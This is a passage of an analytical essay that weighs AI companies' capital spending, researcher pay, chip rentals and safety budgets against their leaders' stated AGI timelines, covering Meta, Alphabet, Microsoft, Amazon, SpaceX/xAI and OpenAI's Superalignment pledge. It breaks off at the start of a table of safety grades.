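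Later accounts have blurred the difference between what Meta offered and what it paid. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) mentions a Meta recruit who left after just one year and whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion. If the Journal is right, he refused that offer, and there is no public evidence that he ever received such a sum. Pay that depends on the share price also costs Meta the least if its AI plans fail, so even with the original offer, Meta was risking less than the reported total.

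Meta's confirmed pay figures cover all its staff. Stock-based pay rose from $16.7 billion in 2024 to $20.4 billion in 2025, according to Meta's annual results (2026). It was $13.7 billion in the first half of 2026, 52% more than a year earlier, according to Meta's second-quarter results (2026). A $1.5 billion offer spread over six years would be $250 million a year, less than 1% of Meta's stock-based pay at the rate of the first half of 2026.

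### Capital spending through 2027

Meta's capital spending was $72.2 billion in 2025. In January 2026 the company expected to spend $115 billion to $135 billion that year. By October it expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion, according to Gerut (2026) in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reported that Meta had spent just over $85 billion in the first nine months. To meet its October forecast, Meta would have to spend about $49 billion to $59 billion in the last quarter, up from $34.9 billion in the third.

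Meta's leaders suggested in April that spending would rise again in 2027, according to *Meta’s CFO Says “Our Expectation Is That Compute Will Be Even More* (Bleeker, 2026). On the July earnings call, the chief financial officer, Susan Li, declined to give a number for 2027 but said Meta was trying to get as much capacity as it could in 2026 and 2027 (Meta, *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026).

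Meta's contracts are more informative. Its October filing lists about $825 billion of future commitments, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026). About $121.4 billion of that is due in 2027, up from $81.7 billion in the filing three months earlier. These payments include rented cloud computing, electricity and the manufacture of headsets and glasses, so they are not a forecast of capital spending.

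The total includes $355.7 billion of leases that have not started yet, with start dates as late as 2036. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that another $454.5 billion is for purchases that Meta generally cannot cancel, mostly for AI infrastructure. The leases and purchases together nearly doubled in six months, from $420.6 billion at the end of March.

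Meta can no longer cover all of this spending from its own business. Its free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was negative $2.1 billion in the third quarter. It has borrowed heavily and plans to issue a new class of non-voting shares.

### What a 0.5% improvement is worth

Suppose a company uses $50 billion of compute a year, and a researcher finds a way to make it 0.5% more productive. The gain is:

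$50 billion × 0.005 = $250 million a year

The $50 billion is a round number, a little over a third of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. A year's compute costs less than a year's capital spending at a company growing this fast, because chips last several years.

As with staff pay at Anthropic, this calculation doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. The researcher could even be working on advertising. Meta's advertising revenue was $59.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $237 billion a year, so a researcher who raised it by 0.1% would be worth nearly as much.

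The result depends heavily on the size of the effect, how long the researcher stays and how fast ideas leak. An idea that rivals have copied still saves Meta money, but it no longer gives Meta an advantage, and competition may force Meta to pass the savings on to customers. The table shows the total value in millions of dollars if Meta spends $50 billion a year on compute and the researcher finds one improvement at the start of each year. It counts each improvement only until rivals copy it, and only for the years the researcher stays.

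| Size of each improvement | Stays 1 year, copied after 3 months | Stays 1 year, copied after 1 year | Stays 4 years, copied after 3 months | Stays 4 years, copied after 1 year | Stays 4 years, never copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12.5 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 500 |
| 0.5% | 62.5 | 250 | 250 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 2% | 250 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The values range from $12.5 million to $10 billion. In the last column, the improvements accumulate, so the researcher's fourth year is worth four times the first. If rivals copy everything within three months, four years of 0.5% improvements are worth $250 million in total, far less than the maximum offered to Tulloch. Rapid copying should therefore lower pay, unless the company is mainly paying for early access to what the researcher learned at a rival.

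No employer knows a researcher's effect in advance, so it has to base pay on the average over many possible outcomes. A researcher with a 5% chance of finding a 10% improvement is worth as much on average as one who is sure to find a 0.5% improvement. The employer should also compare the researcher with the next-best candidate. If that candidate would deliver 0.4%, the better researcher adds only $50 million a year. Meta might still have to pay much more than that, because a rival with as much compute could make the same calculation and bid up the researcher's pay.

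A startup with $500 million of compute a year would gain only $2.5 million from the same 0.5% improvement. A company's decision to spend $50 billion a year can by itself explain offers of up to a few hundred million dollars a year for the best researchers. The offers are then no further evidence of what the company believes. Citing both Meta's pay and its data centers as signs of faith in near-term AGI is largely counting the same evidence twice.

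Meta's accounts are consistent with this. Its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was 66% higher than a year earlier, while stock-based pay grew by 52% and the number of employees fell slightly. This is only a rough check, since the pay figure covers everyone at Meta and includes grants made in earlier years.

Pay would be independent evidence if it were more than the compute could justify. If a researcher could plausibly improve $50 billion of compute by at most 1%, they would be worth up to $500 million a year. An offer of $2 billion a year would then need another explanation, such as a belief that the researcher could bring superintelligence forward, or a wish to keep them away from a rival. The largest reported offer to Tulloch was well below that.

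### The risk of being late

Zuckerberg has mentioned a range of dates for superintelligence without committing to one. In 2025 he thought it was only years away and that the rest of the 2020s would be decisive, according to a summary in AGI Friday's blog post *Zuckerberg's Meta Confusion*. In October 2025 he told investors that some people expected it in a few years and others in "5, 7 years, or longer", but did not say which group he agreed with (Meta, *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025). In July 2026 he said Meta was getting closer to "personal superintelligence", again with no date. His firmest forecast on that call was that within about five years, billions of people would have an AI agent working for them around the clock. This is a product forecast that could come true without AGI.

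Meta's spending therefore can't be compared with a forecast date, and Zuckerberg has defended it without relying on one. In a September 2025 podcast, he said it was quite possible that AI was a bubble and that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, as Molla reported in *Zuckerberg*. But he thought building too slowly was riskier. The sum he was willing to risk misspending was about a third of the $600 billion that Meta had committed to its US data centers and operations through 2028, which also covered new hires, according to Fortune (2025).

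Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence arrives early, *W* the money Meta wastes if it doesn't, and *L* the loss to Meta if it does and the company is late. Heavy spending makes sense if the expected loss from being late is larger than the expected waste:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, which gives *p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

The newsvendor rule applies here too, with early superintelligence in place of high demand. Zuckerberg put *W* at about $200 billion but gave no figure for *L*. One possible figure is the value of the whole company, which would be about $1.5 trillion at 25 times Meta's 2025 net profit of $60.5 billion. The loss could be smaller if Facebook and Instagram survived a rival's superintelligence, or larger if Meta missed out on trillions in new profits.

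Much of the $200 billion might not be wasted either. Zuckerberg said in October 2025 that if superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the extra compute to improve its existing apps and, in the worst case, build new infrastructure more slowly for a while. The table gives the break-even probability of early superintelligence.

| Loss from being late | None of the $200 billion recovered | Half recovered | 90% recovered |
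|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| $1 trillion | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| $1.5 trillion | 12% | 6% | 1% |
| $5 trillion | 4% | 2% | 0.4% |

If being late would cost Meta $1 trillion or more, a 17% chance that superintelligence arrives early is enough to justify the spending, even if Meta recovers none of it. Someone could accept that probability and still think superintelligence will most likely arrive in the 2040s.

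But the formula makes the argument look better than it is, because it assumes that the extra $200 billion determines whether Meta is late. Meta might be late despite the money, or it might have been on time without it. If the money has only a one in four chance of making the difference, the break-even probability is four times as high. With a loss of $1.5 trillion and nothing recovered, it rises from 12% to 47%, which is a fairly confident forecast. With half the money recovered, it is 25%.

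The one-in-four figure is a guess, but Meta had reason to doubt that chips alone would be enough. It released Muse Wonder, which Gerut calls Meta's first frontier model, in October 2026, more than a year after setting up its superintelligence lab. That doubt is another reason to pay researchers so much, since better researchers make the compute more likely to be useful.

How much Meta could recover depends on why superintelligence is late. In July 2026 Zuckerberg said other companies were offering "a significant premium" over what Meta had paid for its compute. If that premium lasted, Meta could sell its surplus at a profit and justify building without believing in superintelligence. Li made a similar case on the same call, saying Meta could serve valuable AI products to its users even if its models weren't among the best. But if AI turned out to be a bubble, as Zuckerberg admitted it might,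 buyers would disappear and Meta could lose most of the $200 billion.

The argument also leaves out the risk of bankruptcy, which was Amodei's main reason for caution at Anthropic. Meta could survive losing $200 billion, since that is about 2.4 years of operating profit at its 2025 level. A loss of that size would have destroyed Anthropic when Amodei was planning his purchases. Zuckerberg and Amodei could therefore have had identical forecasts in 2025 and still bought very different amounts of compute.

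Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that it was right to "aggressively front-load" capacity so that Meta would be ready for "the most optimistic cases". Li's emphasis on 2026 and 2027 fits that plan. For later years, Meta is preparing sites and networks but waiting to decide on servers until it knows how much capacity it needs. A company that expected AGI by about 2028 might well divide its spending this way, but so might one that was short of compute, as Li said Meta was, and had buyers offering a premium for it. The timing of the spending is therefore only slightly better evidence of belief in early superintelligence than the total amount.

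Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so the spending probably reflects his own judgment more closely than it would if he had to win over a board. He has also kept funding Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, through operating losses of $17.7 billion in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025. He may be willing to spend heavily on AI, too, without expecting AGI soon.

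His case for spending also fits fear of a rival, the third explanation in the first section, at least as well as it fits confidence about AGI. On the October 2025 call he said, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting" (Bloomberg, *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors*, 2025).

### Layoffs and departures

In May 2026 Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its staff, at a cost of $1.18 billion in severance. It kept hiring AI specialists, and Li said they were the main reason employee pay was still growing. In October Meta said it would move some of its investment from Reality Labs to AI.

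Meta's job cuts would show only that Zuckerberg thinks today's AI allows smaller teams, though a company that expected AI to do most office work soon might also cut jobs in this way. He said in July that AI was helping his teams build products faster, and Meta's bills for using other companies' models had grown enough for Li to mention them.

The cuts also made very little difference to what Meta could spend on compute. If each of the 8,000 jobs cost Meta $500,000 a year, cutting them would save $4 billion a year, about 3% of its capital spending for 2026. The cuts are easier to explain as an effort to protect profits, since Meta had promised investors that its operating income would be higher in 2026 than in 2025.

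Tulloch had seen Meta's research from the inside, and he probably gave up unvested shares by leaving. If he had thought Meta was about to build superintelligence, he would have had a strong financial reason to stay. But he may have expected a new company to be worth more to him, or simply wanted a change. *Top-Paid Meta AI Researcher Andrew Tulloch Exits Company* (Free Press Journal, 2026) described his reasons as unclear. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that he had put off leaving until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant. That delay doesn't suggest a sudden loss of faith.

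Researchers were moving between all the leading companies that summer. 凤凰网 reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues in August to found a startup. Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left OpenAI the same month to join Meta.

Tulloch's exit is at most evidence of what one researcher thought of his prospects at Meta, and perhaps of how well Meta keeps its recruits, which affects the return on its chips. It is not evidence that Zuckerberg changed his mind about superintelligence. Six weeks after Tulloch announced he was leaving, Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion.

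## Whether spending follows stated dates at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Zuckerberg has spent heavily on AI without committing to a date for superintelligence. Other leaders give dates or refuse on principle. If spending reflected beliefs about timelines, the companies whose leaders expect AGI soonest would spend the most.

Spending does not follow stated AGI dates across these four companies. Elon Musk has given the earliest dates, but his AI business almost certainly spends the least of the four. Alphabet and Amazon each planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026, although Alphabet's Demis Hassabis expects AGI within three years and Amazon's chief executive gives no date.

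### Hassabis's forecast and Alphabet's budget

In October 2026 Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years away, which would mean 2028 or 2029, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. 程 (2026) writes in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* that he had said three to five years earlier in the year, and five to ten for a long time before that. In June he gave a margin of error of no more than a year, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026). The middle of his range therefore moved from mid-2030 to spring 2029 in four months.

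Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and he has proposed what he calls the Einstein test. In Kanchwala's account, a system trained only on knowledge from before 1911 would have to work out general relativity by itself. 程 describes a version in which the system's knowledge stops at 1901 and it has to come up with the results in Einstein's 1905 papers. An AI could meet OpenAI's standard, which is doing most economically valuable work, and still fail either version. If Hassabis used OpenAI's definition, his date might be earlier still.

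Alphabet's capital spending has also grown quickly. The company spent about $91 billion in 2025 and, in February 2026, planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. By July the plan was $195 billion to $205 billion, and Alphabet expected a further increase in 2027, though S&P Global (2026) gives no figure for that year. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, puts 2027 spending at $300 billion. That may be an outside estimate, since Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, postponed giving details until the next results.

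Hassabis's forecast date moved closer while Alphabet's budget rose, as the test predicts, but the timing doesn't fit very well. Data centers take a year or two to build, so Alphabet must have committed to much of its 2026 spending when Hassabis was still saying five to ten years. About 60% of the money goes to servers, which a company can order later than buildings. But by February, eight months before he shortened his forecast to two or three years, Alphabet had already announced its plan to roughly double spending.

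Hassabis also doesn't control the budget. In August he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and told staff that AGI was close, according to Nolan (2026), *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet, has been more cautious. In June 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he expected AGI slightly after 2030. That November he told the BBC that the AI investment boom had "elements of irrationality" and that no company, including Google, would be immune if it collapsed.

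Three months later, Alphabet announced that it would double its spending. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because Pichai had told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much, an argument Zuckerberg later made for Meta. Someone could accept that argument while believing that AGI is ten years away or that parts of the boom are irrational.

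Alphabet also has customers to supply. At the end of 2025, Google Cloud had a $240 billion backlog of signed but undelivered sales, up 55% from three months earlier. Its revenue then doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an operating margin of 36.2%. At that rate Google Cloud would make about $44 billion a year in operating profit, far less than Alphabet's $200 billion of capital spending. Alphabet is therefore building for demand it expects to keep growing fast, but that demand could come from ordinary business customers.

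The capital spending figure leaves out some of the hardware that Alphabet buys or makes for outside customers. Google now sells complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The company didn't explain the increase, but TPU systems awaiting delivery are the most likely cause.

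Alphabet's operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover its capital spending. It spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, 121% of its operating cash flow, and must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth to meet its plan. It raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway. In the third quarter it sold $28.7 billion of new notes and stopped buying back its own shares.

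Alphabet's share price fell more than 11% after the results, even though Google Cloud had doubled its revenue. Gerut quotes one analyst who thought the shares fell because Alphabet was paying with shareholders' money. The fall makes it less likely that Pichai is spending mainly to please investors. Fear of a rival is harder to rule out, because growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and investors worry that AI products are replacing search.

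### Microsoft and Amazon build for other people's forecasts

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, doesn't think AGI is a useful milestone. In February 2025 he told Patel that a company that declared it had reached AGI was engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He said the real benchmark would be the world economy growing at 10% a year. At that rate the economy would double in a little over seven years, compared with 23 years at a more normal rate of about 3%. Nadella's standard includes the time customers need to adopt AI, so if AGI by Hassabis's definition arrived in 2028, Nadella could still reasonably say years later that it hadn't.

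In the same interview, Nadella predicted that companies would build too many data centers and that prices would fall. He said he was happy to be leasing capacity for 2027 and 2028. But Microsoft's capital spending, including equipment leases, then rose from $21.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $37.5 billion in the fourth. By then it equaled 46% of Microsoft's revenue and 105% of its operating cash flow.

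Microsoft's order book explains the 75% increase in nine months, and nothing Nadella said about AGI does. At the end of 2025, Microsoft's business customers had signed contracts for about $625 billion of future sales, and OpenAI accounted for about 45% of that. Nadella can build for OpenAI without believing in AGI, as long as he believes that OpenAI or some other customer will pay.

His colleague Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's own AI development, has made a much bolder forecast. He told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. The two men's forecasts differ so much that almost any Microsoft budget would be consistent with one of them.

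At Amazon, Andy Jassy tends to talk about demand rather than AGI. In June 2025 he told employees that AI would shrink Amazon's office workforce over the next few years. Amazon plans $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from about $131 billion in 2025. The planned amount is 143% of the cash its operations produced in 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to spend $248 billion with Amazon over several years, which is more than Amazon's capital budget for 2026. Google and Microsoft also build for the two labs, so all three companies' budgets partly reflect what Amodei and Altman expect.

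### Musk's dates and xAI's chips

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and SpaceX, his rocket company, bought it in February 2026. He has been forecasting superhuman AI for much longer than that. His dates and definitions have varied:

- In July 2020 he told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years, so by mid-2025.
- In May 2022 he wrote that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029.
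- In April 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than the smartest person in 2025, or within two years.
- In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said it might be smarter than any person by the end of 2026, and would be by the end of 2027.

Musk's 2020 forecast failed. His 2024 forecast also failed if "smarter" means better at nearly all intellectual work, since Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its newest model was not close to replacing its research staff. For the same reason, the end of 2026 now looks too early. His forecasts of 2027 and, more cautiously, 2029 could still prove right. But in both 2024 and 2026 he put the time remaining at one to two years, so his latest date deserves much less weight.

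His company's spending is also hard to compare with the others'. SpaceX aims to have more than a million AI chips running at its Colossus II data center by the end of 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. Assuming roughly that each chip costs $50,000 to $80,000, including its share of the building and power equipment, a million would cost $50 billion to $80 billion over several years, an amount Alphabet spends in one or two quarters.

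xAI did spend an enormous amount for its size. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that it had used $7.8 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2025, while its revenue in the last three of those months was $107 million. Its revenue was growing, so it can't have taken in more than about $320 million over the nine months, and it used at least 24 times that much. Relative to its income, then, the company with the earliest date made by far the biggest bet. But a startup with rich backers usually spends much more than it earns, whether or not it expects AGI.

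### Why SpaceX rents chips to a rival

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent a large part of its computing capacity to Anthropic, whose models compete directly with xAI's Grok. Under the original terms, which Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. Anthropic got all of Colossus (SpaceX's first large data center) and some of Colossus II, where SpaceX was training Grok 5.

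The two companies have since changed the terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. The earliest either side can give notice is January 2027 on the first agreement and March 2027 on the second. IT之家 puts the maximum value at $84.5 billion. But if one side gave notice as early as possible, Anthropic would pay less than $22 billion from November 2026 until the last chips went back at the end of May 2027.

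Renting chips to a competitor seems strange for a company whose leader expects AI to outsmart everyone by 2027. The company may have had chips to spare, since SpaceX told investors that the deal let it earn money from unused capacity. Renting out idle chips wouldn't slow Grok down, but a company that expected to build AGI within a year or so should have had plenty of uses for them. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, its researchers quickly put most of the idle chips to work on other models. If SpaceX had no good use for an entire data center, something other than compute must have been holding xAI back, such as a shortage of researchers or of customers for Grok.

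SpaceX also needed the money. Its AI business had an operating loss of $2.469 billion a quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. The original rent was $3.75 billion a quarter, enough to turn that loss into a profit of about $1.3 billion if serving Anthropic added little to SpaceX's costs. The timing also helped because SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public. In October it reported its first profit as a listed company, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes to the AI business.

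Someone who expects AGI soon could rent out chips now to buy more later. At the costs assumed above, $15 billion a year in rent would buy 190,000 to 300,000 new chips. xAI built its first big data center in about four months, so chips bought with the rent from late 2026 could be running in 2027. They would arrive too late for AGI in 2026, so the trade is hard to reconcile with Musk's earlier date but compatible with his later one.

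Musk emphasized the right to take the chips back, writing on May 28 that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". A lab that thought it might suddenly need all of its compute would want a short term. So would a company renting out chips while prices were rising, because it could charge more at the next renewal. The monthly payment has gone up about two and a half times, though Anthropic may be getting more chips for it. The short term also helped SpaceX when the US securities regulator asked about the filing of the contracts, because SpaceX relied on the 90-day exit to justify not filing them.

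The revised terms weaken the idea that SpaceX was keeping its chips available for AGI. Under the original contract, it could have had them all back by early November 2026. Now it can't get any back before April 2027, so it has given up using them in the last months of 2026, when Musk had said AI might overtake every person. Taking the chips back also wouldn't undo the help a rival has already had from them. If the first company to build AGI wins most of the market, a three-month notice period may be far too long.

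SpaceX may simply want to rent out compute. It expects $300 billion to $500 billion of revenue from its AI infrastructure once it has 10 gigawatts running, IT之家 reports. If that is a yearly figure, it comes to $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, two to five times what Amodei said a gigawatt costs. That would require very strong demand for compute, but SpaceX could profit from that demand without building AGI itself.

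The arrangement is not that unusual, since Google also expects to build AGI and has sold Anthropic at least $121.3 billion of cloud capacity. Musk predicts AGI sooner than Hassabis does, so if he believes his own dates, he should have more to lose by renting to a rival. The best explanation is probably that he has spare chips, needs cash, and privately expects AGI later than he says in public.

### Comparing the four companies

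The table gives the most recent comparable figures. The last column uses cloud revenue as a proxy for the share of chips that serve outsiders. It probably understates that share at Google and Amazon, because cloud computing needs much more hardware per dollar of sales than advertising or shopping.

| Company | Latest date and definition | Capital spending | Relative to operating cash flow or revenue | Outside customers |
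|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 2028–2029: all human cognitive abilities (Hassabis, October 2026) | $195–205 billion planned for 2026 | 121% of 2025 operating cash flow | Google Cloud: 24% of revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
| Microsoft | No AGI date from Nadella, who would look for 10% world growth; most professional tasks by 2027 (Suleyman, February 2026) | $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025 | 105% of that quarter's operating cash flow | Azure: about 27% of revenue, year to June 2025 |
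| Amazon | No AGI date from Jassy | About $200 billion planned for 2026 (February guidance) | 143% of 2025 operating cash flow | AWS: 18% of revenue, 2025 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | End of 2026 or 2027: smarter than any person (Musk, January 2026) | Roughly $50–80 billion over several years for a million chips (estimate) | Cash use at least 24 times revenue, first nine months of 2025 | All of Colossus and part of Colossus II rented to Anthropic |

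Four companies are too few for a real test. Even if dates had no influence on spending, four companies would fall in the predicted order by chance once in 24 times. Only Hassabis and Musk give dates for AGI, and two companies would fall in the predicted order half the time. So the failed prediction shows that other influences are large enough to hide any effect of AGI beliefs on budgets, but it doesn't prove that there is no effect.

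Alphabet and Amazon are the best pair to compare, because both have big cloud businesses and similar budgets. Alphabet doesn't visibly spend more because of Hassabis's forecast, although Amazon's figure includes more spending unrelated to AI. A company's operating cash flow predicts its budget much better than such a forecast does. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all planned to spend 1.2 to 1.4 times their 2025 operating cash flow in 2026. Cloud demand alone can't explain this, since Meta had almost no cloud customers when it made its plans.

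The three ratios may be so close because the companies are rivals. Each can see what the others plan to spend, and each has a profitable business that it could lose if it fell behind. They may all be spending as much as investors and lenders would accept, in which case their budgets would be similar even if their leaders' forecasts were decades apart.

Alphabet had $1.08 trillion in long-term commitments in the third quarter, some running past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That is about two years of its current revenue, compared with eleven years at Anthropic, whose chief executive expects AGI sooner than Hassabis does. The timeline theory predicts this difference, but Anthropic grew eightfold in ten months, and a company growing that fast would have to make large commitments for its size even if it expected only ordinary customer demand.

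A better test would track one company's spending as its AGI forecast changes. Hassabis brought his forecast date for AGI forward by more than a year between June and October 2026. If his forecast affects Alphabet's budget, the company should raise its planned spending for 2027 and 2028 by more than the growth of its cloud backlog would justify.

### Researchers who left Google

Google has been losing some of the people best placed to judge its chances of building AGI. Southern's *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026) reports that in one week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Gemini, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. Two more Gemini researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also left for Anthropic. The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) says that a quarter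 of departing DeepMind researchers now go to Anthropic. But it wrongly includes Jeff Dean, who left to start his own company, so its count may not be reliable.

Pay could explain why researchers have left Google. 凤凰网科技's *谷歌为何突然流失多位AI人才？* (2026), which relays a Business Insider article, reports that Google mostly rewards researchers with shares in a company already worth more than $4 trillion, while OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares before going public. If building AGI added $5 trillion to a company's value, Google's shares would rise by about 125%, and OpenAI's would rise by 400% from its November valuation of $1.25 trillion. A researcher would then have to think Google about 3.2 times as likely as OpenAI to build AGI first for grants of equal value to have the same expected gain.

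A researcher who leaves Google may therefore believe in AGI more strongly than one who stays. Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate machine learning research, which suggests he doesn't think AGI is far off. He could also have left because he lost confidence in Google, whose Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months late by August. Whatever his reason for leaving, Alphabet still has a stake in his success because it invested in Discovery Loop and will supply the company's compute.

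Google has not raised pay as fast as its spending on chips. Alphabet's stock-based compensation was $8.6 billion in the third quarter, 36% more than a year earlier, while its capital spending rose by 114%. The compensation figure covers all employees and includes older grants, so a few people may have received much larger raises. But if researchers are worth more when they direct more compute, Google's best researchers became much more valuable to it in 2026, and its rivals had good reason to outbid it for them.

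Very large payments don't always keep people for long. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion in a licensing deal that brought Shazeer back from Character.AI, the startup he had co-founded. He reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal but stayed for about 20 months.

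## How much labs spend on safety

Leaders who think AGI is near and dangerous have a reason to pay for research on controlling it. According to Quartz, Dario Amodei wrote in 2026 that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to use it. OpenAI has warned of human extinction. Critics argue that if these companies spend very little on safety, their leaders can't really believe the warnings.

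The argument is hard to test because none of the main AI companies seems to have published a safety budget. The best-documented evidence is a promise OpenAI made in 2023.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would study how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, wrote that superintelligence could arrive this decade. They aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, or by July 2027, which is eight months before the date OpenAI now gives for an automated AI researcher. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", on top of its work on the safety of existing products. Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches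 Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, just after Sutskever and Leike resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received close to 20%. OpenAI's managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. When Leike left, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware.

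Kahn's sources were anonymous, partly because OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back shares from former employees who criticized it. Altman said OpenAI had never done so and would change the agreements. The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start. But they all agreed that there was a shortage, and Leike's public account supports them.

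Even so, it is hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise. One source told Kahn that the team never learned how the company would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, the team was on schedule when OpenAI closed it. The company had also promised the compute to superintelligence alignment rather than to one team, and the four years don't end until July 2027.

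The pledge was therefore too vague to be good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed. The refused requests are better evidence, because managers had to choose each time between this research and another use of the same chips.

Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI moved the team's roughly 25 remaining members into its broader research. Altman and Greg Brockman said the company would focus on testing the models it was developing rather than on theories about later ones. By August, nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

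OpenAI has since set up new teams, which it described in a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI. Johannes Heidecke leads Safety Systems and Mia Glaese leads Alignment, and their projects include detecting deceptive models and "Automating Alignment". "Automating Alignment" sounds close to Superalignment's original plan to build an AI that could do alignment research and run it on vast amounts of compute. OpenAI did not say how many people or chips these teams have.

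### A fixed amount in a growing company

The pledge covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's share would have shrunk quickly as the company added more, even if OpenAI had delivered all the pledged compute at once and kept it running for four years. OpenAI says it had about 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023, and 20% of that is 0.04 gigawatts.

| Date | OpenAI's compute in gigawatts | Share represented by 0.04 gigawatts |
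|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 7% |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 2% |
| End of 2026 | Over 5 (Dylan Patel's estimate) | Under 1% |

If the pledge meant 5% a year, the shares would be a quarter as large. They would be larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. But they would fall even faster if measured by calculations rather than electricity, because newer chips perform more calculations with the same power.

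At Amodei's price of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, 0.04 gigawatts would cost $400 million to $600 million a year. That would have been a huge budget for a team of 25, but it is only 2% to 3% of the $19.2 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. OpenAI may already be using more than 0.04 gigawatts for alignment research without trying to keep its promise.

### What the companies disclose now

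The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a number, "10+". Anthropic and Meta named their safety teams but didn't say how big they were. xAI did not answer the survey, and the institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

The institute also collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and a panel of seven experts graded it. The existential safety grade covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people. The paper counts include only technical research relevant to extreme risks.

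| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety grade | Safety papers in 2024 | Safety papers in 2025 | Safety papers, January to May 2026 | Money for outside safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
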